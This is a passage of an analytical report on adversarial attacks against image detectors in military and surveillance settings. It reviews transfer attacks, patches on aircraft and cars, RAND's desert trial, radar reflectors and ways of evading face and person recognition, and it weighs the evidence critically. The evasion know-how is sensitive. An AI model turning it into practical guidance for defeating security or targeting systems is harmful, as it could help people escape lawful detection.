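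The finished surrogate classified only 67.0% of ordinary digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples computed on it. For a surrogate that started with 150 standard test images, the figure was 84.2%. The perturbations were large, changing pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people could still read the digits. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.2% and 88.9% of the examples made to attack them. Defences that hide or flatten the target's gradient did not stop the attack, because the attacker takes the gradient from the surrogate.

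Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's architecture, meaning the type, number and size of its layers, had a limited effect. This conclusion is open to doubt because the share of examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures, and the best surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

Later methods combine queries with ready-made surrogates. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker uses several public models, weighted equally at first, to make an image, submits it to the target, and adjusts the weights according to the returned scores. In one test, 96% of attempts produced the chosen wrong label within 50 queries. An attacker can also do without a surrogate. The method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) adjusts a patch using only the detector's confidence scores,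 and suppressed detections by two convolutional detectors and one transformer-based detector.

Query attacks are most relevant to software that an agency buys on the open market, because an opponent may be able to buy the same product and test patterns on it in private.

### Why models share weaknesses

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because their perturbations line up with a model's weights, and models trained for the same task would have similar weights. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), this held for small datasets, but work in 2017 found that it did not for models trained on ImageNet.

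The leading explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that fragile patterns in the training pictures really do predict the label. Two models trained on similar pictures will therefore probably both learn these patterns, and a perturbation that disturbs them will mislead both models. To test whether the weakness comes from the pictures or from the network, they rebuilt a training set so that each picture kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. A new network with ordinary training on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture.

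Experiments on superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts inside a network, support the same idea. Stevinson and colleagues found that toy networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

The most direct test on larger models comes from Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of faked or altered faces, one for each combination of six backbones (the main body of a network), two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network receives before its specific task) and five sets of fake images. They attacked each detector, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels, and tested the resulting images on the other 59. One attack method was AutoAttack, a standard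 bundle of strong attacks, and the other averaged over small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, much as a designer does for a printed pattern.

| What surrogate and target shared | Gain in success rate, AutoAttack (points) | Gain in success rate, averaged attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

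The results for the averaged attack fit the shared-features account well, because the models' training data mattered more than their design. For AutoAttack, the backbone mattered most, and shared training images added little. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two methods exploit different kinds of similarity between models. They trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much chance in training affected the results.

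Other findings fit the account less well. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, built adversarial examples that use no predictive features. Crawford's team traced many of the weakest attacks to flaws in a single network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that different ordinary classifiers were sensitive to input regions with almost no similarity, and that attacks transferred only weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, had similar sensitive regions, and attacks made with simple projected gradient descent transferred between them about as well as those made with a leading specialised method.

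Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fragile patterns, yet it does not reduce the transfer of attacks from that model to others, which suggests that models share more than those patterns. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) offers an explanation. Adversarially trained models rely more on visible parts of objects, which many other models also use, so a perturbation computed on such a model damages widely shared features. This agrees with the argument in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that fragile and sturdy features rest on the same underlying patterns. Transfer in the other direction is harder, and *RobustBlack* (2024) cites experiments in which attacks computed on ordinary surrogates failed against adversarially trained targets.

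*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains what two models must have in common for an attack on one to work on the other. If two networks give the same output for every image but encode images differently inside, any altered image that fools one must fool the other. A change made directly to the first network's internal values will probably do nothing useful in the second, because the same values represent something else there. Tests on image classifiers supported this. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate that reacts to changes in the picture in a similar way to the target, even if it works differently inside.

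Attacks probably transfer mainly because different models share features. This does not reliably predict how often a given attack will transfer, so researchers still have to measure that case by case.

### What knowledge of the target is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, measured how much an attacker gains from intelligence about the target. They trained a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it labelled 73% of clean test images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method in five cases that differed in what the attacker knew. In every case but the first, the attacker had to train a surrogate model.

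| What the attacker had | Drop in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with every parameter | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

In the case with training data only, the target had 64 hidden layers and the surrogate had 32. As a check on the last case, the surrogate's training pictures were heavily blurred, as if the two sides had used different sensors. The target's accuracy was then 20%, compared with 18% without the blurring.

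Random guessing would be 10% accurate, so the model was close to useless in all five cases. An attacker with neither the data nor the architecture lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with a maximum drop of 65. Zhang and colleagues warn that they deliberately used a simple model and dataset and that results will vary.

The experiment probably understates how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model, because the single-step attack is weak against a known model and transfers comparatively well to others. Mamede and colleagues used stronger attacks and found a far wider gap between known and unknown models. Their attacks fooled the detector used to compute them more than 99% of the time, but attacks computed on a single surrogate fooled other detectors on average only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the averaged attack.

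Zhang and colleagues at RAND also tried two defences based on secrecy. In the first, the defender splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part and fields only one. If an enemy steals that model, the defender replaces it with a spare the enemy doesn't know. However, each model learns from less data. With the data split three ways, the models kept 10% to 12% accuracy under an attack without inside knowledge, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. The split models therefore did only slightly better than the full model did after a theft, when it kept 8%. The team thought spares might be worth having only where theft was very likely.

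The second defence scrambles every image in a secret way, for instance by shuffling its pixels, before passing it to the model. This made the attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But shuffling destroys the local structure that convolutional networks use to recognise things, and the model's accuracy fell by 20%. If that means percentage points, as it does elsewhere in the study, accuracy fell to about 53%. Few commanders would accept that loss in daily use to guard against an attack that may never happen.

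### Transfer between current detectors

Surveillance and targeting mostly rely on object detectors, and recent measurements of how well attacks transfer between detectors have produced conflicting results. Much of the research uses YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process an image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, an older design, first proposes regions and then labels them, while the DETR family uses transformers.

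*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) put computed patterns on the clothing of pedestrians in rendered scenes and counted how often detectors missed the pedestrians. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 worked on YOLOv2 87% of the time. Patterns from YOLO models worked on Faster R-CNN between 4% and 30% of the time, and the low end of that range is no better than plain white, grey or random patterns, which caused that detector to miss about 6% of the time. Patterns from a DETR model worked on YOLO models about 74% of the time, but patterns from YOLO models worked on the DETR model between 16% and 62% of the time.

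In another comparison in the same paper, a pattern computed on YOLOv2 had a success rate of 79% against Faster R-CNN. This is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 30%, and it suggests that the rates depend heavily on details of the test. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. In an earlier digital test, reported in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), images altered to fool YOLOv8 also fooled Faster R-CNN 80% of the time, compared with 16% for an older method. That attack could alter the whole image, which is much easier than covering part of a jacket.

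Patterns can also go out of date. Huang and colleagues tested YOLOv2-based versions of seven published patches and their own pattern against detectors released between 2023 and 2025. With six of the seven published patches, YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found at least 92% of the pedestrians. Their own pattern cut this to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still found 92%. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports more success with a different method, whose patches were trained on older detectors and stayed effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR2.

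A YOLO model's version number alone is a poor guide to how well an attack will work on it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on several YOLO models and measured average precision, the detection score from which mAP is calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average precision fell by 0.50 for a small YOLOv9 model and by 0.18 for a large one. The small models also did worse than the large ones on a harmless reference pattern, so some of that difference is not due to the attack.

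Transfer is weakest when the surrogate performs a different task from the target. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN and four YOLO versions by only three to four points. YOLOv8, for example, fell from 36.7 to 33.4. Adding image noise lowered it to 15.9, but the comparison has no result for noise alone, so the patch may have contributed little to that drop. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches designed against convolutional detectors could mislead transformer classifiers, but it left a comparison with random patterns to future work, so some of the errors may come simply from covering part of the image.

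### Public models inside secret systems

A classified detector may be built from a public model. Engineers commonly start from a published checkpoint, the saved parameters of a trained model, and fine-tune it on their own images. In the deepfake experiments, the averaged attack succeeded 27% to 33% of the time when surrogate and target had the same kind of pretraining, and 6% to 12% when they did not. Mamede and colleagues infer that fine-tuning does not erase weaknesses acquired in pretraining. An opponent who can guess which checkpoint an agency started from could therefore have a useful surrogate even if the agency keeps all of its own images secret.

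Public datasets create a similar link. For their aerial tests, the RAND researchers trained one model on xView, a public dataset of overhead images. Academic work on radar relies on MSTAR, a US Air Force collection showing ten classes of vehicle, because few other radar datasets are public. A developer who combines one of these datasets with secret images still shares training data with anyone who downloaded it.

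Mamede and colleagues estimated how often an attack still transfers between detectors when the attacker lacks the most useful information about the target. For each target, they excluded every surrogate with the same backbone and every surrogate trained on all of the target's fake images. At least one perturbation from the remaining surrogates fooled the target for 64% of images on average, compared with 96% when they allowed every other detector as a surrogate.

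The 64% is an upper bound for that pool of surrogates, because the researchers could see which perturbation had worked. An attacker who can query the target may get close to that figure. A crew painting a vehicle has to choose one pattern in advance, and a single surrogate picked without inside knowledge gave only 7% to 20%. Secrecy therefore helps most when the enemy cannot query the system, as with a detector on board a drone, provided the enemy does not capture one. All these figures come from digital tests.

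Experiments on robust classifiers suggest that if several allies harden their detectors with similar adversarial training, an attack that fools one is more likely to fool the others, even if their architectures differ. Nobody appears to have tested this on military detectors.

Zhang and colleagues advised the US Department of Defense to protect its training data and the details of its models, even though such secrecy had saved only ten points of accuracy in their experiment. They also advised the department to repeat the measurements on the models it uses.

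## Hiding vehicles and equipment from aerial and radar imagery

Most measurements so far come from image files rather than physical tests. To hide a truck from a drone, a crew has to change the truck or the ground around it, with no control over the aircraft's height, angle or camera. Researchers have experimented with parked cars, a moving Jeep, die-cast models and patches pasted onto pictures of aircraft. Their results seem to conflict because they were trying to solve very different problems.

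### The view from above

An overhead image has few pixels to spare for any one vehicle. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ from the camera covers

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. Doubling the distance halves the width of everything in the picture. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, worked with VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs in which half the labelled objects are no more than 34 pixels across. Satellite images are usually coarser. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up 15 pixels by 6.

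The camera's angle also matters, because a roof patch that looks square from directly overhead looks like a thin strip when the camera is low on the horizon. Designers allow for this by averaging over many views, which weakens the pattern. Outdoor conditions changed the vehicle's appearance in RAND's desert trial, where strong sun caused glare, the wheels threw up dust, and trees hid parts of the vehicle. Printing also fades colours, as the chart printed by Shrestha and colleagues showed.

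Some of these obstacles also make the detector less accurate, even when there is no attack. When Woo and Lee added their simulated weather to overhead images of cars without patches, the detector's mAP fell from 56% to 34%.

### Patches on aircraft

Parked aircraft are hard to hide under nets because they are large and their outline often shows through. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tested whether a small computed patch could hide an aircraft from a detector instead. The team came from the Dutch research institute TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. They pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images to attack the detector YOLOv2, with full knowledge of the model. Parked aircraft can face in any direction, so the patch had to work at every rotation, and the resulting patterns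 were mostly circular.

For comparison, they also pasted on squares of random noise. The table gives the detector's average precision, counting its results on the untouched images as 100%.

| Patch | With random noise | With the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, 20% of its width and length | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| On the aircraft, 10% of its width and length | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the aircraft, 20% of its width and length | 99.0% | 83.3% |

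The large patch reduced detection the most, but nearly half of that effect came from covering part of the plane. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself works, because a patch of noise the same size had little effect. On an aircraft 40 metres long and wide, the small patch would measure 4 metres by 4. A less colourful version was much less effective, and splitting the patch into two smaller ones did not improve the result.

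Adhikari and colleagues did not print any patches. They expected a printed one to have a similar effect, because the training had included rotation, noise and changes of contrast, and because printed patches had already worked against person detectors at ground level.

### Printed patches on parked cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) went a step further in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by printing their adversarial patches. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead pictures of cars and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. They used photographs of two places to compute patches for each one. The first was a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the second was a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres.

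One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. The other was three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car. A driver could park between the strips without altering the car.

Du and colleagues judged the patches by the objectness score, and Woo and Lee later adopted the same two measures. In a digital test, the same image exists with and without the patch, so the scores can be compared car by car. The average objectness reduction rate is

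$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{E_j}\sum_{l=1}^{E_j}\frac{s_{j,l}-\hat{s}_{j,l}}{s_{j,l}}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $E_j$ the number of cars detected in image $j$, $s_{j,l}$ the score of car $l$ without the patch and $\hat{s}_{j,l}$ its score with it. Outdoors, no two frames match exactly, so they divided the average score over all frames with the patch by the average over all frames without it:

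$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{with}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{without}}}$$

This is the objectness score ratio, where a bar marks an average and a lower value means a stronger attack. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.18, the ratio is 0.2, an 80% reduction. At a ratio of 0.75, the same score would fall only to about 0.68, and a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would still report the car.

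In the side street, the roof patches lowered the scores of two cars by 66% to 80%, whether the cars were moving or parked, in sun or in shade. This is consistent with the 71% reduction in the digital tests. In the car park, the three cars' scores fell by 79%, 49% and 25% outdoors, compared with 88% in the digital tests.

These outdoor results lack a control, because Du and colleagues printed no random patterns. In their digital tests, a random roof patch lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. The scores of two of the three cars in the car park therefore fell no more than a random printed patch might have caused. The street scores fell much further than covering the roof would explain. In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues strengthened the case for such controls when they found that an ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the misses their optimised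 decals caused in four object detectors.

Woo and Lee returned to the same problem in June 2026. They recomputed the patches for YOLOv3 with full knowledge of the model, and added a third layout with one strip on each side of the car. Their digital results for the side street, where the detector's mAP on clean images was 56.2%, were:

| Placement | Objectness reduction, computed | Objectness reduction, random | mAP, computed | mAP, random |
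|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Two strips, one on each side | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

Woo and Lee emphasise the 85.51% figure and conclude that strips around the car are the strongest attack in digital tests, while the roof patch is stronger outdoors. But the roof patch was also slightly stronger in the digital tests when measured by mAP, so the change in ranking between digital and outdoor tests depends partly on the measure.

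The outdoor results in their comparison are also reused. The table credits them to Du and colleagues, and all eleven ratios and the numbers of frames match those of 2021. The evidence that the roof patch works better than the strips outdoors therefore comes from a single trial, which compared them directly only twice, both times on parked cars in the sun. The ratio was 0.25 for the roof patch and 0.43 for the strips on the grey car, and 0.29 and 0.75 on the white car.

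Woo and Lee's explanation for this is plausible. Strips on the ground work by changing the car's surroundings, so they must lie in exactly the right place relative to the car, and a small error or a change of viewpoint disrupts that alignment. The car may also hide part of a strip when viewed from a tenth-floor balcony, whereas a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view.

### RAND's Jeep in the desert

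The RAND team ran a harder test, and the patches failed. Zhang and colleagues describe the test in their report for the US Department of Defense, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. A drone followed a Jeep around a desert property in California and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The team fixed printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

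The researchers computed the patches with full knowledge of three Faster R-CNN detectors. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on pictures of a Humvee taken by a low-flying drone. The technical paper includes a fourth detector, which was not trained on overhead images and found almost nothing even without a patch.

The RAND report says the patches reduced detection rates to nearly zero in digital tests, based on mean average precision (mAP), a measure that also counts false detections against a model. With the larger patch, mAP fell from 45% to 0% for the aircraft-photograph model, from 71% to 2% for the Humvee model, and from 5% to 2% for the satellite model, which had hardly worked even without the patch. The Humvee model's mAP fell because the patch filled the image with false boxes, but its average recall, the share of real vehicles it detected,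 fell only from 77% to 73%.

Hartnett and colleagues chose an attack that raises the detector's total loss, so false positives help it as much as false negatives. They note that putting such a patch on the vehicle one wants to hide makes little sense, since the false boxes would mark the spot. They did so anyway to film the patch against many backgrounds. Du and colleagues computed their patches with the patch objective described earlier, which lowers the objectness score directly.

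According to the RAND report, the patches had some effect outdoors from about 100 feet (30 metres), where two of the detectors reported the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height they had no effect, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. According to the technical paper, the team could not find any frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are consistent if detecting the Jeep as two objects does not count as hiding it. The team also tested every patch on every detector, and the patches failed against detectors they were not computed for as well.

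Hartnett and colleagues then investigated why the printed patches had failed. The patches worked when pasted digitally into the desert footage, so the unfamiliar landscape was not the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the prints also produced false boxes, so the printing had not destroyed the pattern. The remaining explanation was scale. The patch for the satellite model was 160 pixels wide in images where each pixel covered 30 centimetres, which corresponds to 48 metres on the ground. The team printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times too small. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

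The failure is therefore good evidence that a patch stops working after a large change of scale. It is weaker evidence about patches designed for their real size. Du and colleagues had designed theirs this way, using photographs of the street where they would park the cars. Hartnett and colleagues did train one patch with random changes of size, between half and double, but it did no better.

### How large a patch would have to be

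Zhang and colleagues inferred from the trial that an adversarial patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at real reconnaissance distances, so it could protect only a stationary target. A reconnaissance aircraft might fly at 25,000 feet and look sideways at a target 250 kilometres away. The football-field estimate fits the 48 metres in their own design, which is almost exactly the width of an American football field.

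RAND's limit of 100 feet (about 30 metres) doesn't hold as a general rule. The patches of Du and colleagues were slightly smaller than RAND's and worked from 40 and 60 metres. Distance is not a limit in itself, because the vehicle shrinks in the image along with the patch. If a 4.5-metre car is 100 pixels long in the image, a 1.2-metre patch on its roof is about 27 pixels wide, whether the camera is at 50 metres or 5,000. The small patch in the Dutch tests covered only 1% of the box around the target aircraft and still worked in overhead images, though only digitally.

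RAND's inference is most convincing for detectors that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the roof patch used by Du and colleagues would cover about 4 pixels by 3, and their strips would be narrower than one pixel. Du and colleagues' highest camera was 60 metres up, though they describe their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to build detectors that work at the smallest possible scale, because this would force an enemy to use very large patches.

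The simulations by Shrestha and colleagues support the same conclusion, since their decal's success rate fell steeply as the camera rose and fewer pixels covered the decal.

In the physical test, the printed decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs of die-cast cars at comparable heights, but the test was too small to show that printing weakened the decal. The result is consistent with a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the comparable rate in simulation was 12.1%. The 95% upper limit after $n$ failures in $n$ trials is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, assuming that the trials are independent. The photographs came from only seven independent camera poses, and with $n = 7$ the limit rises to 35%.

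Video gives a detector many chances to find a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, even a patch that works in 99% of frames would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to follow it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

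### When the patch itself is conspicuous

A patch that hides a vehicle from a detector may still reveal where the vehicle is, because the patch itself can be detected. Van Etten, of IQT Labs, tested this with 24 patches designed to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in the VisDrone photographs, again digitally and with full knowledge of the detector. He measured performance by F1, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The detector averaged 0.55 on unpatched vehicles and 0.38 on patched ones. He then used ten of the 24 patches to train a second detector to find patches instead of vehicles. It averaged 0.68, about 24% higher than the first detector's score on unpatched vehicles. Ten patches from earlier research were even easier to detect, with a score of 0.999.

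Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but they were also easier to detect. Two black-and-white patches were exceptions to this trade-off and scored only 0.12 and 0.13 with the patch detector. Van Etten suspects this was because they looked unlike the ten training examples. If so, a defender would have to keep adding new kinds of patch to the training set, and he does not say how many would be enough.

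A patch can even make a vehicle easier to recognise. Shrestha and colleagues found this when they tested a model that tended to miss the plain roof of a box truck. A grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of cases. Their optimised decal also improved the outline on average, but by less than an ordinary decal of the same size did.

All of these attackers had a copy of at least one model under attack, and few of them took a full-size vehicle outdoors:

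| Study | Knowledge of the model | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Full | Digital images only |
| Du and colleagues | Full | Digital images, then real cars outdoors |
| Zhang and colleagues; Hartnett and colleagues | Full, plus patches tried on other models | Digital images, then a real Jeep outdoors |
| Van Etten | Full | Digital images only |
| Woo and Lee | Full | Digital images; outdoor figures from Du and colleagues |
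| Shrestha and colleagues | Full for two models, none for nine others | Simulation, then die-cast models |

No printed pattern in these trials hid a vehicle outdoors from an overhead detector that the attacker had never seen. The RAND team came closest to testing this, and its patches also failed against the detectors they were made for.

### Heat and radar

Every camera in these trials recorded visible light, so the outdoor results for printed patches are weak evidence of how patches would perform in thermal imagery. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that a surface gives off, which depends on its temperature and material. A pattern of coloured inks on one sheet of paper would largely disappear in a thermal image, because the whole sheet is at nearly the same temperature. An attacker would have to create a pattern of warmer and cooler areas, or of materials that radiate differently,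 and keep it stable as the engine and the sun heat the vehicle.

In synthetic aperture radar, the aircraft supplies its own radio pulses, so the radar works at night and paint colour is irrelevant. Smooth metal and right angles return strong echoes and look bright. The images are hard for an untrained person to read, which makes automatic recognition attractive. Zhang and colleagues cite classifiers that identify more than 99% of the cropped vehicle images in the public MSTAR collection.

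Researchers had fooled such classifiers by the time of the RAND report, but only by altering image files. Reproducing those alterations physically is difficult because they brighten some pixels and darken others, whereas someone on the ground can mostly only add to the energy the radar receives, by reflecting its pulses or transmitting signals.

The simplest tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source. It largely avoids the problem of scale that made the printed patches fail. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure nearby objects.

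They tested the idea entirely by computer, on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes. They trained a detector to find each vehicle and name which of ten types it was, then added the calculated echo of a reflector to the images:

| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

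An attacker can put a reflector on a vehicle without knowing anything about the model. Researchers tried to use the detector's loss to compute the best positions for three reflectors, but the standard search method got stuck. When they tested every position on a few images, the reflectors worked best bunched around a single vehicle.

The fall to 32% may include vehicles that the detector found but labelled as the wrong type, as well as vehicles it missed, because the score counts both errors and the report does not separate them. The recovery to 56% shows that a detector can learn to ignore a reflector it has seen in training, in the same central position. Zhang and colleagues did not test the retrained model on reflectors of other sizes or in other positions. They expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, would hide a scene completely, but the bright spot would then alert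 the radar operator, who might check the area with an ordinary camera.

Transmitters are a more serious threat. A digital radio frequency memory device records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy, which can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image. It requires accurate tracking of the radar, but it can deceive a human analyst as well as a model. An enemy with this device would have little reason to use it only for patterns that fool software alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI recognition does not appear to give radar any new weakness that an enemy would exploit in practice, though they tested only simulated reflectors and leave transmitters to a separate study.

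## Evading cameras that recognise faces, people and number plates

A street camera is much closer to its subject than a reconnaissance drone is, so a pattern on a shirt fills far more of the picture than one on a vehicle's roof. Software can use the footage to detect people, compare faces and read number plates. These are separate tasks, so an attack on one doesn't necessarily affect the others. For example, a shirt that stops the software detecting a pedestrian leaves the face uncovered, so face comparison may still work.

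### What counts as a face match

The list of numbers that a face-matching model produces for each face is a vector, often with several hundred entries. If the software scales every vector to length 1, it can measure the similarity of two faces $u$ and $v$ by the angle $\theta$ between their vectors:

$$s(u,v) = u \cdot v = \cos\theta$$

The squared distance between the vectors is $2 - 2s$, so a higher similarity $s$ means a shorter distance. The software treats the two pictures as showing the same person if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

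*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, which means avoiding recognition, from impersonation, which means being recognised as a specific other person. Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.4, and a traveller's live picture scores 0.7 against their own passport photo and 0.05 against a stranger's. To dodge, the traveller has to bring the 0.7 below 0.4, and it doesn't matter which way the picture's vector moves. Impersonating the stranger means raising the 0.05 to 0.4, which works only if the vector moves towards that stranger's face. A random change is unlikely to do this, because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Real faces are not random directions, but dodging is still easier than impersonation.

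Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. At a threshold of 0.6, the dodger in the example has to lower their similarity score by only 0.1 instead of 0.3.

At a passport gate, impersonation is a more serious risk than evasion. A traveller who fails to match the passport photo has to wait at the closed gate for an officer to check them, but an impostor who matches gets through, and the log shows a routine crossing under someone else's name. Evasion is the more serious risk when police search a crowd for wanted people, because someone who evades recognition raises no alert. A false match gives an officer a chance to notice the mistake, though it also has consequences for the person stopped, which a later section describes.

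### Glasses, face patches and reflections

The spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues printed in 2016 could help the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else, depending on how they computed the pattern. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, treats the frames as the model for later physical attacks on face recognition. Researchers have since put computed patterns on face masks and medical bandages, which attract less suspicion. According to the survey, anti-spoofing software can detect such flat accessories, and they often fail against commercial systems that the attacker cannot query.

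Anti-spoofing software checks whether the camera is pointed at a live face or at a mask, photograph or screen. Some researchers have tried to evade it with 3D-printed patches that follow the shape of the face. According to the survey, such patches evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems in physical tests. This is stronger evidence than a result on a public research model, because the attackers did not build the products they tested.

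*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a way to impersonate someone without altering the attacker's face or the camera. It uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which glass reflects an image so that it seems to appear in the scene behind the glass. The reflection adds another person's features to the attacker's face, and the camera records a blend of the two. The researchers built the attack from consumer electronics and tested it on five open-source face-recognition models. All five accepted the impostor, though at varying rates. The blended face also passed software checks for spoofs and for morphs, which are pictures made by merging two people's faces.

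An officer at a staffed gate would probably notice an object between a traveller and the camera. The attack seems a greater threat at unattended doors and in identity checks that people complete at home.

*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) notes that this research rarely covers commercial face-recognition cameras. Its attack displays a computed patch on a smartphone screen. The paper reports that the patch evaded recognition better than earlier methods in tests on commercial face-recognition services and one real camera, with no access to the camera's model. The camera tests did not include impersonation, so the result matters more for crowd surveillance than for passport gates.

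*Adversarial Camouflage* notes that recent physical attacks on face recognition often need special equipment or a pattern computed for one person's face. These requirements are little obstacle to an intelligence service preparing a single agent, but they make the attacks impractical for a crowd of demonstrators.

### Clothing against person detectors

A person detector draws a box around each person in an image without needing to identify them. Other software may then track the boxes, count them or judge how the people inside them behave. According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed the first physical patch against such detectors in 2019. They optimised it to lower the highest detection score in each picture. Each side of the patch was a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's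 box, or about 37 centimetres for someone 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide.

The 2019 patch did no better than randomly generated camouflage in a recent digital test. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, tested both on a rendered person against the YOLOv5 detector. The detector missed the person 12.6% of the time with the patch and 12.8% with the random camouflage.

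Patch size explains much of this. When the team repeated the 2019 pattern over all of the person's clothing, the miss rate rose to 62.1%. Two newer patches repeated the same way reached 94.6% and 97.2%, about the same as the team's own design, AdvTiles, at 97.5%. AdvTiles is therefore only slightly more effective than existing patterns that cover the same area. Its advantage is that it looks like ordinary camouflage.

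Distance also changes the results. The table gives the share of digital test images in which the detector missed the person. It includes AdvTexture, a repeating fabric pattern that Hu and colleagues published in 2022. In these tests, the pattern covered only part of the clothing.

| Distance from camera | AdvTiles | AdvTexture | 2019 patch | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 16.8% |
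| 6 m | 93.0% | 41.4% | 13.9% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 39.5% | 21.7% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 39.5% | 28.1% | 32.2% |

The detector is less likely to detect distant people whatever they wear, so both the 2019 patch and random camouflage seem to work better with distance. Subtracting the result for random camouflage shows how much the computed pattern contributes. For AdvTiles, that contribution falls from 79 percentage points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres. A camera on a tall pole may well be more than 9 metres away, although a longer lens would offset the distance.

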